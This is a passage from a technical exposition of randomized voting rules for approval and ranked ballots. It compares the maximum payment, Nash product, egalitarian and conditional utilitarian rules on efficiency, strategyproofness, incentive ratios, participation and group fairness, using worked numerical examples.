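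1. The highest score at the start becomes the target. Voters who like an outcome with that score give it their shares, splitting them evenly if they like several such outcomes. Their multipliers then stay fixed.
2. The multipliers of all other voters rise at the same rate until another outcome reaches the target.
3. The supporters of that outcome who have not yet spent give it their shares, and their multipliers stop rising. The last two steps repeat until everyone has spent their share.

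In the five-voter example, the target is d's score of 3, and voters 1, 2 and 5 give d their shares. The multipliers of voters 3 and 4 then rise together to 1.5, where a's score reaches the target. At that point b and c each score only 2.5, with 1.5 from one of these two voters and 1 from a voter who has already spent their share. Voters 3 and 4 therefore give their shares to a, and the mixture is again 2/5 on a and 3/5 on d.

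Unlike the maximum payment rule, this rule is always efficient. An outcome's score never exceeds the target, because once the score reaches it, all the outcome's remaining supporters spend their shares and their multipliers stop changing. At the end, every outcome with positive weight has the target score, and no outcome has a higher one. This satisfies the efficiency test described earlier, with the multipliers as the positive numbers assigned to the voters.

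The seven-voter example shows the difference between the two rules. Option a sets the target at 5, and the two voters who like d have not yet spent. When their multipliers reach 2, d has a score of only 4, but b and c each have 5 because three voters who have already spent still count as supporters of each. One of the two voters then spends their share on b and the other on c. This avoids the waste, but gives each of them a utility of 1/7 instead of 2/7.

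### Maximising the product of utilities

The Nash product rule chooses the mixture that maximises the product of the voters' utilities, u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ. One very low utility greatly reduces this product, so the rule favours voters who are doing badly, though less strongly than the egalitarian rule does.

Let S(x) be the sum of 1/uᵢ over all voters i who like x. A mixture maximizes the product exactly when S(x) is n for every outcome with positive weight and at most n for every other outcome. Adding a little weight to x increases the logarithm of the product at the rate S(x), so if any outcome had a higher S(x) than one with positive weight, moving some weight to it would increase the product. All outcomes with positive weight must therefore have the same S(x). This common value is n because the weights p(x) sum to 1, and adding up p(x) × S(x) over all outcomes gives uᵢ/uᵢ = 1 for each voter.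 The condition is also sufficient because the logarithm of the product is a concave function of the mixture.

In the five-voter example, putting 2/5 on a and 3/5 on d gives voters 1, 2 and 5 utility 3/5, so each contributes 5/3 to the outcomes they like. Voters 3 and 4 have utility 2/5, so each contributes 5/2.

- S(a) = 5/2 + 5/2 = 5
- S(b) = 5/2 + 5/3 = 25/6, or about 4.17
- S(c) = 5/3 + 5/2 = 25/6
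- S(d) = 5/3 + 5/3 + 5/3 = 5

Both outcomes in use have the value 5 and the other two have less, so this is the Nash mixture.

Voters can also reach it by adjusting their own spending. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2020), in *Funding Public Projects*, describe a process in which each voter repeatedly divides their 1/n share among the outcomes they like, in proportion to those outcomes' current weights. If a voter likes b and d, and d currently has twice the weight of b, the voter gives 2/3 of the share to d and 1/3 to b. Each outcome's new weight is the sum of the contributions to it. In the five-voter example, the weights start equal and change as follows.

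| Round | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.467 |
| 5 | 0.264 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.522 |
| 10 | 0.342 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.563 |
| 20 | 0.390 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.594 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0 | 0 | 0.600 |

The first round gives the mixture of uncoordinated equal shares, because voters who see equal weights split their shares evenly. (The second happens to match random priority in this example.)

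A voter with utility uᵢ gives (1/n) × p(x)/uᵢ to each outcome x that they like. Adding this up over x's supporters shows that each round multiplies x's weight by S(x)/n, so the weight grows when S(x) is above n and shrinks when it is below. In the late rounds, b and c lose about a sixth of their weight each time, because S(x)/n is about (25/6)/5 = 5/6 for both. Thomas Cover proved in 1984, in work on investment portfolios, that this process converges to the maximum. It must start with some weight on every outcome, because an outcome with zero weight never gains any.

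At the limit, the voters' contributions show how the Nash mixture divides into individual shares, as the random dictator principle requires.

Brandl and colleagues discuss donations and taxes as applications. Italian taxpayers can direct 0.5% of their income tax to a single organisation of their choice, and in 2017 more than 10 million did so, directing over 300 million euros in total. If taxpayers could list several organisations, the Nash product rule could take account of overlaps between their lists and still spend each person's money only on organisations they had listed. When contributions are unequal, the rule raises each person's utility to the power of the amount they contribute before multiplying. The rule also accepts numerical utilities, and then spends each contribution only on outcomes to which the contributor gives a positive utility.

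The maximum payment, fair utilitarian and Nash product rules all give the same mixture in the five-voter example, but not in the seven-voter one. In the seven-voter example, CUT gives the same mixture as the fair utilitarian rule.

| Rule | Mixture | Utility of the voter who likes a, b and c | Utility of the four who like a and one of b and c | Utility of the two who like d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
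| Maximum payment | 5/7 a, 2/7 d | 5/7 | 5/7 | 2/7 |
| Fair utilitarian | 5/7 a, 1/7 b, 1/7 c | 1 | 6/7 | 1/7 |
| Nash product | 1/3 each on a, b and c | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The Nash product rule is efficient here and gives the most to the two voters who like d, which leaves less for the four in the middle.

Its results are harder to explain to voters. The weights can be irrational numbers, and Aziz and colleagues doubt that checking the condition by hand would persuade a layperson. An outcome with the highest weight in each of two districts can also get less weight when the districts vote together than it got in either one. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, outcome a leads with 60% in one district and 60.8% in the other, but gets only 55.8% in the pooled vote. This cannot happen under the maximum payment rule. If both districts put the same outcome first, its pooled weight lies between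 its two district weights, and the same holds for second place and below as long as the districts' orders agree.

### Why voters may hide a popular outcome

Rules that respond to how well voters are doing give voters a reason to appear worse off than they are. Suppose voter 1 likes x and y, voters 2 and 3 like only x, voter 4 likes y and z, and voter 5 likes only z. If everyone votes honestly, the maximum payment, fair utilitarian and Nash product rules all put 3/5 on x and 2/5 on z, so voter 1 has utility 3/5.

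If voter 1 instead claims to like only y, the shares of voters 2 and 3 still go to x. Under the fair utilitarian and Nash product rules, x now gets 2/5 and y and z get 3/10 each, so voter 1's true utility rises to 7/10. Under the maximum payment rule, all three outcomes tie with two supporters each. Voter 1 gets 4/5 if the tie is broken in favour of y and is no worse off otherwise.

The lie works because voter 4's share can go to either y or z. When voter 1 appears satisfied with x, these rules give less weight to voter 1's support for y, and voter 4's share goes to z. CUT counts that support in full, so even when everyone is honest, it splits voter 4's share between y and z, and voter 1 gets 7/10.

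Aziz and colleagues show that a false ballot can at most double a voter's utility under the Nash product rule, whereas under the other two rules the largest possible factor of increase grows with the number of voters.

### Weak rankings and the maximal recursive rule

Aziz proposed the maximal recursive rule in *Maximal Recursive Rule* (2013). It adapts CUT to rankings by using lower ranks to break the remaining ties.

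1. Start with all outcomes and a total weight of 1.
2. Each voter finds their best outcomes in the current set. An outcome's score is the number of voters who count it among their best. Each voter gives 1/n of the set's weight to the highest-scoring of their own best outcomes, dividing it evenly if several tie.
3. Outcomes that exactly the same voters count among their best form a group, and the group keeps the total weight of its members.
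4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat within each group, using only the voters' preferences among its members. When all voters are indifferent within a group, its members split the weight evenly.

Aziz illustrates the rule with three voters and five outcomes.

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c and d tied for first, then e |
| 2 | a and b tied for first, then c and d tied, then e |
| 3 | c and e tied for first, then a, then d, then b |

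In the first round, a, b and c have a score of 2, and d and e have 1. Voter 1 splits a third of the weight among a, b and c, voter 2 splits a third between a and b, and voter 3 gives a third to c. This gives a and b 5/18 each and c 8/18. Voters 1 and 2 count both a and b among their best and voter 3 counts neither, so a and b form a group with weight 10/18. Only voter 3 prefers one of the two, a, so a gets the group's whole weight. The result is 5/9 on a and 4/9 on c, while random priority gives 1/2 to each.

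The difference comes from b, which is dominated by a and ends with no weight. If b were not on the ballot, voter 1 would split their share evenly between a and c, and each would get 1/2. The rule therefore gives an outcome more weight when a near-copy of it is on the ballot, as CUT does when duplicates are not merged.

The maximal recursive rule is the same as CUT on approval ballots, including those in the five-voter example. On these ballots, members of a group have the same supporters, so lower ranks do not distinguish between them.

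When voters submit rankings, the rule is ex post efficient and sometimes avoids the waste of random priority. In the earlier example with four voters and weak rankings, voters 1 and 2 each give their shares to the better-supported of their two favourites. The result is the even lottery on a and b, which every voter prefers to random priority's mixture. On other ballots the rule is as wasteful as random priority. Brandl and colleagues note that this is unavoidable, since it follows from their theorem on extensions of random dictatorship.

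On rankings, the rule meets only the weaker version of strategyproofness, meaning that no false ballot produces a mixture that stochastically dominates the one from the honest ballot. Aziz proves the slightly stronger result that a voter never gains by lying if they care first about the probability of getting a favourite and consider the next rank only to break ties. On approval ballots, the rule is fully strategyproof.

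Voters with other utilities can gain by misreporting. Suppose voters 1 and 2 rank a first, b second and c third, voters 3 and 4 rank b and c joint first and a last, and voter 5 ranks c first, b second and a third. Honest ballots give 2/5 to a and 3/5 to c, because voters 3 and 4 choose c, which has more support than b. If voter 1 claims that a and b are tied for first, b and c have equal support, and the mixture becomes 1/5 on a and 2/5 on each of b and c. Voter 1 loses 1/5 of a but gains 2/5 of b, and so benefits if b gives them more than half the utility of a, with the utility of c set to zero.

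*Rank Maximal Equal Contribution* (2017) describes a simpler rule. Each voter's share goes to whichever of their tied favourites the most voters rank first, with ties broken by the number of second places, and so on. A dominated outcome always loses this comparison to the outcome that dominates it, so this rule is also ex post efficient.

### When more support lowers an outcome's weight

A rule for approval ballots is monotonic if an outcome's weight never falls when one more voter approves it and nothing else changes. Without this property, a sports club competing for part of a city budget could be better off with fewer supporters.

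Every strategyproof rule is monotonic. Let p be the mixture when a voter approves a set A, and q the mixture when the voter also approves x. If the voter truly likes only A, strategyproofness requires p(A) ≥ q(A). If the voter also likes x, it requires q(A) + q(x) ≥ p(A) + p(x). Adding the two inequalities gives q(x) ≥ p(x).

Rules that are not strategyproof can also be monotonic. Under the maximum payment rule, an extra approval for x does not change the count for any other outcome before x's turn. So x's turn comes no later than it would have without that approval, and at least as many of x's supporters still have their shares to give to it. Brandl and colleagues prove that the fair utilitarian rule is monotonic too.

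Under the Nash product rule, an outcome can lose weight when another voter approves it. The smallest example that Brandl and colleagues found has nine voters and four outcomes. One voter approves only w, one approves w and x, one approves w and y, two approve x and z, two approve y and z, and two approve x, y and z. The rule puts 1/3 on w and 2/3 on z. If the first voter also approves z, the weight of z falls from 66.7% to 65.8%. The first voter no longer depends on w, so the rule moves about half of w's weight to x and y, each approved by one of w's other two supporters. Since supporters of z also approve x or y, z loses a little weight as well. Brandl and colleagues found no example with a large drop.

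Uncoordinated equal shares and the maximum payment rule are the two extremes of a family that Aziz and colleagues call sequential payment rules. Each rule has a payment schedule that sets how much of their share a voter pays for the first of their liked outcomes to be chosen, for the second, and so on. The schedule may depend on how many outcomes the voter likes. Its payments must add up to the whole share and may never increase from one outcome to the next. In each round, the outcome for which voters offer the most in total receives those payments and is out of later rounds.

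Under the maximum payment rule, voters give their whole share to the first chosen outcome they like, while under uncoordinated equal shares they divide it equally among all the outcomes they like. The 1/3-multiplicative rule falls between the two, with each contribution a third of the one before. A voter who likes two outcomes gives 3/4 of their share to the first and 1/4 to the second. In the five-voter example, d is chosen first, then a, then b and c.

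| Rule | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncoordinated equal shares | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| 1/3-multiplicative | 3/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/2 |
| Maximum payment | 2/5 | 0 | 0 | 3/5 |

The 1/3-multiplicative rule comes closer than any other rule in the family to satisfying a demanding fair share axiom for groups. But Aziz and colleagues prove that only the two rules at the extremes of the family are monotonic.

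Every rule in between fails because two effects combine. Approving an extra outcome can reduce what a voter offers for the others, which can change the order of the rounds. That order affects how much each outcome receives, because voters give less to later outcomes.

An example with eight voters shows both effects under the 1/3-multiplicative rule. One voter likes only x, one likes only y, two like x and z, three like y and z, and one likes y and two outcomes that nobody else likes. The initial offers, measured in shares, are about 3.94 for y, 3.75 for z and 2.5 for x. After y is paid, the three voters who like y and z offer less for z, and its total falls to 2.25. So x comes next and receives 2.5 shares, or 31% of the weight.

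If the voter who likes only y also approves x, this voter's offer for y falls from 1 to 3/4, which lowers y's total to 3.69 and puts z first. By the time x is funded, the two voters who like x and z have already contributed to z, so each offers only 1/4 for x. Even with the new supporter's 3/4, x receives 2.25 shares, or 28%.

The theorem assumes that voters may approve any number of outcomes. If everyone must approve at least two, a rule in which each voter offers first 2/3 and then 1/3 of their share is also monotonic, because approving another outcome no longer changes these offers.

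## Lying, abstaining and the limits on what one rule can achieve

Voters can't gain by lying under random priority or the conditional utilitarian rule (CUT), but the result can be inefficient. The fair utilitarian and Nash product rules are efficient, but voters can sometimes gain by lying. Approval voting, which gives all the weight to the outcome with the most supporters, is efficient and strategyproof, but a voter who dislikes the winner gets nothing. Once there are more than a few voters and outcomes, every rule for approval ballots has at least one of these three faults.

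### Approval ballots

The theorems that support this claim all combine efficiency and strategyproofness with a fairness condition. The weaker the fairness condition, the more rules the theorem excludes.

Duddy used the most demanding condition, proportional sharing. For every group of voters, the outcomes that at least one member likes must together receive at least the group's share of the electorate, so at least 3/10 for three voters out of ten. In 2005, Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong required only individual fair share, a utility of at least 1/n for each voter. They conjectured that even positive share, which requires only that every voter's utility be above zero, would be too demanding. For a retailer that passes on donations, positive share means that each customer approves of at least one charity that receives money. Brandl and colleagues proved the conjecture in 2021.

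| Theorem | Fairness condition | Must the rule treat voters alike and outcomes alike? | No rule exists from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duddy | Proportional sharing | Yes | 5 voters and 4 outcomes |
| Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong | Individual fair share | Yes | 5 voters and 17 outcomes |
| Brandl and colleagues, short proof | Positive share | Yes | 5 voters and 4 outcomes |
| Brandl and colleagues, computer-aided proof | Positive share | No | 6 voters and 4 outcomes |

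The short proof requires only one lie. It uses the five-voter example, except that voter 4 truly likes a and d instead of a and c.

1. On the honest ballots, swapping a and b turns voter 4's ballot into voter 5's and the reverse, and leaves the other three ballots unchanged. A rule that treats voters alike and outcomes alike must therefore give a and b the same weight. This weight is positive, because voter 3 likes only a and b. Voter 4 dislikes b, so voter 4's utility is below 1.
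2. Voter 4 now claims to like a and c, which produces exactly the ballots of the five-voter example. There, swapping b and c exchanges voter 1's ballot with voter 5's and voter 3's with voter 4's, so b and c must have the same weight. Efficiency does not allow both to have positive weight, so both have zero, and all the weight is on a and d.
3. Voter 4 truly likes both a and d, so the lie has raised voter 4's utility to 1.

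Adding voters who like only d, or outcomes that nobody likes, extends the argument to larger groups. The table shows how this lie affects the results of some familiar rules.

| Rule | Voter 4's utility when honest | After the lie | What the rule lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | 1 | 1 | Positive share: voter 3 gets nothing |
| CUT | 0.90 | 0.80 | Efficiency |
| Random priority | 0.85 | 0.67 | Efficiency |
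| Nash product | 0.87 | 1 | Strategyproofness |
| Egalitarian | 0.75 | 1 | Strategyproofness |

Under CUT and random priority, b and c keep some weight after the lie, and this waste is what makes the lie unprofitable.

The short proof does not cover rules that favour particular voters or outcomes, and Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong could not tell whether such a rule could satisfy efficiency, strategyproofness and positive share together. Brandl and colleagues showed that with six voters none can. Whether a mixture satisfies efficiency or positive share depends only on which outcomes have positive weight. They therefore replaced strategyproofness with a much weaker condition that also depends only on those outcomes, and that rules out only lies that raise the liar's utility from below 1 to exactly 1. They gave the resulting finite problem to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a list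 of logical conditions can all hold at once, and it found that these could not.

The resulting proof uses 386 sets of ballots. In the first, one voter likes only w, one likes only x, and the other four like w and y, x and y, w and z, and x and z, respectively. Positive share requires some weight on both w and x. Efficiency rules out weight on both y and z, because moving equal amounts from y and z to w and x would help the first two voters without hurting anyone. Three combinations of outcomes remain possible. The proof then changes one ballot at a time until each combination leads to a contradiction.

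The conflict disappears when every mixture of undominated outcomes is efficient, because CUT is then strategyproof, efficient and fair in Duddy's sense. This holds with at most four voters or at most three outcomes, or when the outcomes can be arranged on a line so that each voter likes an unbroken stretch of it. The ballots in the short proof can't be arranged this way, because voter 3 likes a and b, voter 4 likes a and d, and voter 5 likes b and d, and no line puts all three pairs side by side. A false ballot could break the pattern and make CUT inefficient, but no voter would gain by casting one.

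### Weak rankings

Approval voting is efficient and strategyproof on approval ballots, but it can leave some voters with nothing. On weak rankings, which allow ties, even a rule that may leave some voters with nothing cannot have both properties unless it favours particular voters or outcomes.

In the earlier example with four voters and weak rankings, random priority gives a and b probability 5/12 each and c and d 1/12 each, although all four voters prefer an even lottery on a and b. This one case is easy to fix. Swapping a with b and c with d exchanges voter 1's ranking with voter 2's and voter 3's with voter 4's, so an even-handed rule must give a and b equal probability, and c and d equal probability. The only efficient lottery that does so is the even one on a and b.

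The repair causes problems for other sets of ballots, which voters can reach by lying. Brandl and colleagues trace these connections through thirteen sets of ballots in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*. The last set is as follows.

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | c, then a and b tied, then d |
| 2 | b, then a and c tied, then d |
| 3 | a, then d, then b and c tied |
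| 4 | b, c, a, d |

Every voter has a single favourite here, so an extension of random dictatorship must put 1/2 on b and 1/4 on each of a and c. If voter 4 instead claims that b and c are tied for first, the earlier steps imply that the rule must put 1/2 on each of b and c. The lie leaves the chance of b unchanged and replaces a 1/4 chance of a with a 1/4 chance of c, and voter 4 prefers c to a. It therefore raises voter 4's expected utility under every set of utilities that fits voter 4's true ranking, so the rule fails even the weaker version of strategyproofness.

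In 2018, Florian Brandl and co-authors published a theorem that does not assume the rule extends random dictatorship. With at least four voters and four outcomes, no rule for weak rankings that treats voters alike and outcomes alike is both efficient and strategyproof in the weaker sense. A computer generated the original proof, which covers 47 sets of ballots in 14 pages, and the researchers checked it with a second program. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* gives a two-page proof that a person can follow.

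Weakening strategyproofness therefore helps a good deal only when voters cannot report ties. On strict rankings, the proportional-to-squares rule passes the weaker test. The lie described earlier, in which a voter abandons c for b, lowers that voter's chance of getting c, so the result does not stochastically dominate the honest one. Another rule that passes picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise picks uniformly at random from all outcomes. On weak rankings, however, no rule that always picks a Condorcet winner when one exists passes even the weaker test.

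Random priority passes the weaker test on weak rankings because it is only ex post efficient. It also needs to give outcomes unequal chances. Organisers might prefer a simpler lottery, in which the vote selects a set of outcomes and each has the same chance. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* proves that, with at least three voters and three outcomes, any such rule that is ex post efficient and passes the weaker test always picks from the favourites of one or two fixed voters. On strict rankings, by contrast, an even lottery over all outcomes that somebody ranks first meets both requirements.

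### Excluding voters from outcomes they claim to dislike

One way around the impossibility is to reduce what voters can gain by lying. In *Fair mixing*, Aziz and colleagues show how a voter can gain under the egalitarian rule, which puts the worst-off voters first. Suppose voter 1 likes a and b, voter 2 likes only b, and voter 3 likes only c. If everyone votes honestly, b and c each get probability 1/2, so voter 1 has utility 1/2. If voter 1 claims to like only a, each outcome gets probability 1/3, and voter 1's true utility rises to 2/3.

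This lie is a form of free-riding. Voter 2 needs b anyway, so voter 1 can hide an interest in b to shift some of the weight to a, and still enjoy b. If b is a club meeting, the organisers can turn voter 1 away, since voter 1 claimed to be unable to attend. Voter 1 then gets only the 1/3 on a and would have done better to be honest. A cable broadcaster can block programmes in the same way, but no one can exclude people from an over-the-air broadcast or a cleaner river.

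A rule is excludable strategyproof if lying never pays under such exclusions. Let L be the outcomes a voter truly likes and L′ those on the false ballot. If the honest ballot produces the mixture p and the false ballot produces q, the condition is

p(L) ≥ q(L ∩ L′),

where L ∩ L′ contains the outcomes that the voter both likes and claims to like.

Aziz and colleagues prove that the egalitarian rule meets this condition, is efficient and gives every voter at least 1/n. It escapes the impossibility because exclusion makes it pointless to hide liked outcomes. This kind of lie matters most because, as Brandl and colleagues note, the impossibility for even-handed rules remains even if voters can lie only by leaving liked outcomes off their ballots.

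Exclusion does not deter voters from claiming to like outcomes they dislike, so the egalitarian rule itself has to make such lies unprofitable. Suppose voter i has utility u when honest and then claims to like more outcomes. The rule first sets the utilities of the voters below u, and i's extra claims do not change what it can give them. Given what those voters receive, the rule had already raised the lowest utility among the remaining voters, including i, as high as possible, to u. A mixture that truly gave i more than u would therefore have to push another of these remaining voters below u. But i's extra claims only make i look easier to satisfy, so the rule still keeps the others at u or above, and i cannot gain.

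The Nash product rule fails this weaker condition too. In an example with 36 voters and four outcomes, four voters like only a, which gets 41.6% of the weight. If one of them also claims to like b, the weight on a rises to 41.8%. Excluding that voter from other outcomes would not deter the lie, because the voter only wants a. The gain is tiny, though, and the voter would need to know everybody else's ballot to find it.

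### How much a lie can gain

Some failures of strategyproofness matter less than others, so Aziz and colleagues (2026) measure them by the incentive ratio. This is the largest factor by which a lie can multiply a voter's utility, over all ballots and all lies. A strategyproof rule has a ratio of 1.

The maximum payment rule does very badly on this measure. Suppose that of 100 voters, 47 like only a, 3 like a and b, 48 like b and c, and 2 like only c. Outcome b has the most supporters, 51, and receives their shares. Then a gets 47 shares and c gets 2, so the two voters who like only c have utility 0.02. If one of them also claims to like a, then a ties with b at 51 supporters. If the tie-break favours a, those 51 shares go to a, and the remaining 49 voters give their shares to c. The liar's utility rises from 0.02 to 0.49. Exclusion would not stop this lie either, since the liar does not like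 a.

In examples of this kind, the factor grows in proportion to the number of voters. It cannot exceed n, because the rule gives every voter at least 1/n to begin with. The fair utilitarian rule's ratio also grows in proportion to n, and the egalitarian rule's grows in proportion to the number of outcomes, m. (An even lottery on all outcomes would give everyone at least 1/m, so the egalitarian rule does too, and no lie can gain a factor of more than m.)

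Under the Nash product rule, the ratio is 2 for any number of voters and outcomes. The proof uses the condition that identifies the Nash mixture. Let p be the Nash mixture on honest ballots, q the mixture if voter i lies, and r the mixture if i abstains.

1. For any mixture s, the ratios uⱼ(s)/uⱼ(p) add up to at most n over all voters j. Their sum is an average of the values S(x) defined earlier, each of which is at most n.
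2. Apply this to r. The ratios of the n − 1 other voters add up to at most n, so their product is at most (n/(n − 1))ⁿ⁻¹, which is less than e, or about 2.72. Voter i's ballot therefore cannot reduce the product of the others' utilities by more than a factor of e. This is true of a false ballot as well as an honest one.
3. The others' product is highest under r. Under q, it is more than 1/e of that, and so also more than 1/e of its value under p. The n − 1 ratios uⱼ(q)/uⱼ(p) therefore have a product above 1/e. Since an average is never below the geometric mean, their sum is more than (n − 1) × e^(−1/(n − 1)), which is more than n − 2.
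4. By step 1, all n ratios uⱼ(q)/uⱼ(p) add up to at most n. That leaves less than 2 for the liar.

The argument also shows that no group can lie in a way that more than doubles every member's utility. Aziz and colleagues extend the same bound beyond approval ballots to all concave utility functions, under which a blend of two mixtures is worth at least the corresponding blend of their values.

Under the Nash product rule, a lie can nearly double a voter's utility. Suppose 101 voters like only x, 100 like all of y₁ to y₁₀, and ten more each like x and a different one of the y outcomes. The rule gives x just over half the weight and divides the rest equally among the y outcomes, so the voter who likes x and y₁ has utility of about 0.57. Now suppose this voter claims to like only y₁. Each y outcome still has 101 supporters, but y₁'s extra supporter appears to like nothing else, while the extra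 supporters of the other nine also like x. The rule therefore moves all the weight on those nine outcomes to y₁. Only x and y₁ then have positive weight, and the liar likes both, so the liar's utility is 1. In larger versions of the example, the ratio of the two utilities approaches 2.

Other efficient and fair rules are unlikely to do better. Aziz and colleagues prove that the ratio is at least 2 for every rule that maximises a sum of the form h(u₁) + … + h(uₙ), where h is increasing and strictly concave. This includes rules that come very close to maximising total utility. The bound also applies to every rule that satisfies efficiency and Duddy's proportional sharing, treats all voters alike and all outcomes alike, and keeps the same mixture when an outcome with zero weight is removed from the ballot. A rule that mixes a little of the Nash mixture with an even lottery on all outcomes can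 achieve a lower ratio, but it wastes weight on outcomes that hardly anyone likes.

Worst cases are a poor guide to how tempting lies are in an ordinary vote, so Aziz and colleagues also ran simulations. They generated 1,000 sets of ballots for each group size and searched each set for the most profitable lie any voter could tell. In the independent model, each voter approves each outcome with probability 0.3. The spatial model places voters and outcomes at random in a ball, and voters approve nearby outcomes. In the ranking model, voters' rankings vary around a common one, and each voter approves a random number of outcomes from the top of their ranking. The table gives the results for 100 voters and ten outcomes. Each cell shows how often somebody could gain by lying, followed by the average of the largest factor by which anyone could gain.

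| Rule | Independent | Spatial | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product | 100%, 1.12 | 100%, 1.18 | 100%, 1.11 |
| Fair utilitarian | 92%, 1.17 | 75%, 1.14 | 70%, 1.10 |
| Egalitarian | 97%, 1.74 | 100%, 1.74 | 99%, 1.73 |
| Maximum payment | 99%, 2.52 | 89%, 1.79 | 90%, 1.29 |

Under the Nash product rule, some voter could gain by lying in every set of ballots, but the most that any of the 100 voters could gain was typically less than 20%, and the largest gains were around 50%. The fair utilitarian rule did about as well on average despite its bad worst case, although its largest gains were usually by a factor of 2 to 3. Under the egalitarian rule, some voter could nearly always do much better by free-riding, which meant approving only the outcomes they liked that had no weight. The maximum payment rule was the least predictable, and in one case a voter could multiply their utility by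 37.

These figures probably overstate the danger of lying, since they are calculated for a liar who knows all the other ballots and can work out the best response. A voter who guesses the other ballots wrongly can lose by lying. The figures still suggest that, for organisers who want an efficient rule, lying is a smaller risk under the Nash product rule than under the egalitarian rule, unless they can enforce exclusions.

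### Accepting some waste

The remaining option is to keep strategyproofness and fairness and give up efficiency, as CUT does. Its efficiency loss was small on average in simulations but can be considerable in the worst case.

CUT also wastes nothing in one sense, because it has the highest total utility of all rules that spend each voter's share on outcomes that voter likes. A mixture that is better for some voters and worse for none would have a higher total, so it must spend part of some voter's share on an outcome that voter dislikes. In the five-voter example, the improvement on CUT puts 3/10 on a and 7/10 on d. Only three voters like d, and their shares come to 6/10, so the other 1/10 must come from voters 3 and 4. Neither loses any utility compared with CUT, but together they now control less than their two shares. Anyone who regards the shares as belonging to the voters, as with donations,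 may not see this as an improvement.

### Whether it pays to vote

Voters can also influence the result by abstaining. A rule satisfies participation if no voter does better by abstaining. Strict participation requires that voting make a voter strictly better off, unless the voter would have utility 1 without voting. Aziz and colleagues consider strict participation important for public budgets, because people who feel that their vote changes nothing may stop voting, and the ballots would then misrepresent opinion.

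Random priority, CUT and the Nash product rule all satisfy strict participation on approval ballots.

- **Random priority.** Take any order of the other voters and insert voter i somewhere. If i already liked the winner, i still likes the winner afterwards. If not, i had nothing to lose, and wins by coming first.
- **CUT.** Suppose that without i, K of the other n − 1 voters give at least part of their shares to outcomes i likes. Voter i's utility is then at most K/(n − 1). When i votes, i's support breaks their ties, so all K give their whole shares to outcomes i likes, and i adds a share as well. The new utility is at least (K + 1)/n, which is higher unless K was already n − 1.
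- **Nash product.** Voter i's arrival adds a factor uᵢ to the product. If i's utility fell, the old mixture would have a higher product than the new one, which is impossible. If i's utility stayed the same, the old mixture would still be a maximum. But S(x) was n − 1 for every outcome with positive weight, and it now has to be n. It stays at n − 1 for any outcome that i dislikes, so the old mixture can remain a maximum only if i likes everything in it.

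The egalitarian rule satisfies only the basic version. Voting never hurts a voter, but someone whose ballot matches another voter's gains nothing by voting. In the example with three voters, the rule gives 1/2 to each of b and c. If 97 more voters who like only c join, the mixture stays the same, because the rule compares utility levels and ignores how many voters are at each level. One supporter of b then counts as much as 98 supporters of c. Aziz and colleagues find this acceptable when a club has to offer essential training to all its members, but not when a city divides its budget.

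The fair utilitarian rule can fail even the basic version, although it never lowers an outcome's weight when that outcome gains an approval. The smallest failure Brandl and colleagues know of has 45 voters and five outcomes. They found none with four outcomes and up to 14 voters, or with five outcomes and up to ten voters, so the problem may be rare in small groups.

A club that can turn people away would ideally have an efficient rule that is safe under exclusion and also takes numbers into account. In a June 2024 lecture, Moulin listed two versions of the question of whether such a rule exists as open. One version requires strict participation, and the other requires unanimous fair share, which guarantees s voters with identical ballots a utility of at least s/n. Duddy's proportional sharing is a stronger condition that implies unanimous fair share. In 2023, Brandl and colleagues reported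 that they knew of no efficient rule that meets this stronger condition and is safe even just against voters who add outcomes they dislike to their ballots.

No rule that maximises a sum h(u₁) + … + h(uₙ) with h strictly concave is excludable strategyproof, and only the Nash product rule among them satisfies unanimous fair share. Approval voting and the egalitarian rule, the two extremes of this family, are both excludable strategyproof, but neither satisfies unanimous fair share. A rule that settles the question would therefore have to balance the voters' interests in some other way.

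## What groups of voters are guaranteed

Unanimous fair share protects only voters who cast identical ballots, and such groups are often small. Two club members who can both come on Tuesdays may differ on all the other days. In the five-voter example, no two ballots are the same, so unanimous fair share guarantees each voter only 1/5. But voters 3 and 4 both like a, and stronger axioms take this into account.

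### From positive share to the core

All but the weakest of these axioms are based on the idea that each of the n voters is entitled to 1/n of the decision power, so a group G of s voters is entitled to s/n.

| Axiom | Whom it protects | What it requires of a mixture p |
|---|---|---|
| Positive share | Every voter i | uᵢ(p) > 0 |
| Individual fair share | Every voter i | uᵢ(p) ≥ 1/n |
| Unanimous fair share | Every group G with identical ballots | uᵢ(p) ≥ s/n for each member i |
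| Group fair share | Every group G | The outcomes that at least one member likes have total weight of at least s/n |
| Average fair share | Every group G with an outcome that all members like | The average of uᵢ(p) over the members is at least s/n |
| Core fair share | Every group G | No mixture q has (s/n) × uᵢ(q) ≥ uᵢ(p) for every member i, with > for at least one |

Group fair share is another name for Duddy's proportional sharing. If 30 of 100 club members are free on Tuesdays, Wednesdays or both, but on no other day, at least 30% of the meetings must fall on those two days. This requirement does not determine how the meetings are divided between the two. According to *Exploring Welfare Maximization and Fairness in Participatory Budgeting* (2024), the axiom also extends to weak rankings, by counting the outcomes that members rank at the top. Random priority still satisfies the axiom in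 this case, by the argument given earlier.

Average fair share applies to any group of s out of n voters who all like some outcome. The group could give each member a utility of at least s/n by putting its s/n share of the probability on that outcome, and the axiom requires the members' average utility to be at least this high. Guaranteeing s/n to every member is sometimes impossible. Suppose voter 1 likes only a, voter 2 likes a and b, and voter 3 likes only b. The group of voters 1 and 2 would then require a probability of at least 2/3 on a, and the group of voters 2 and 3 at least 2/3 on b, which add up to more than 1.

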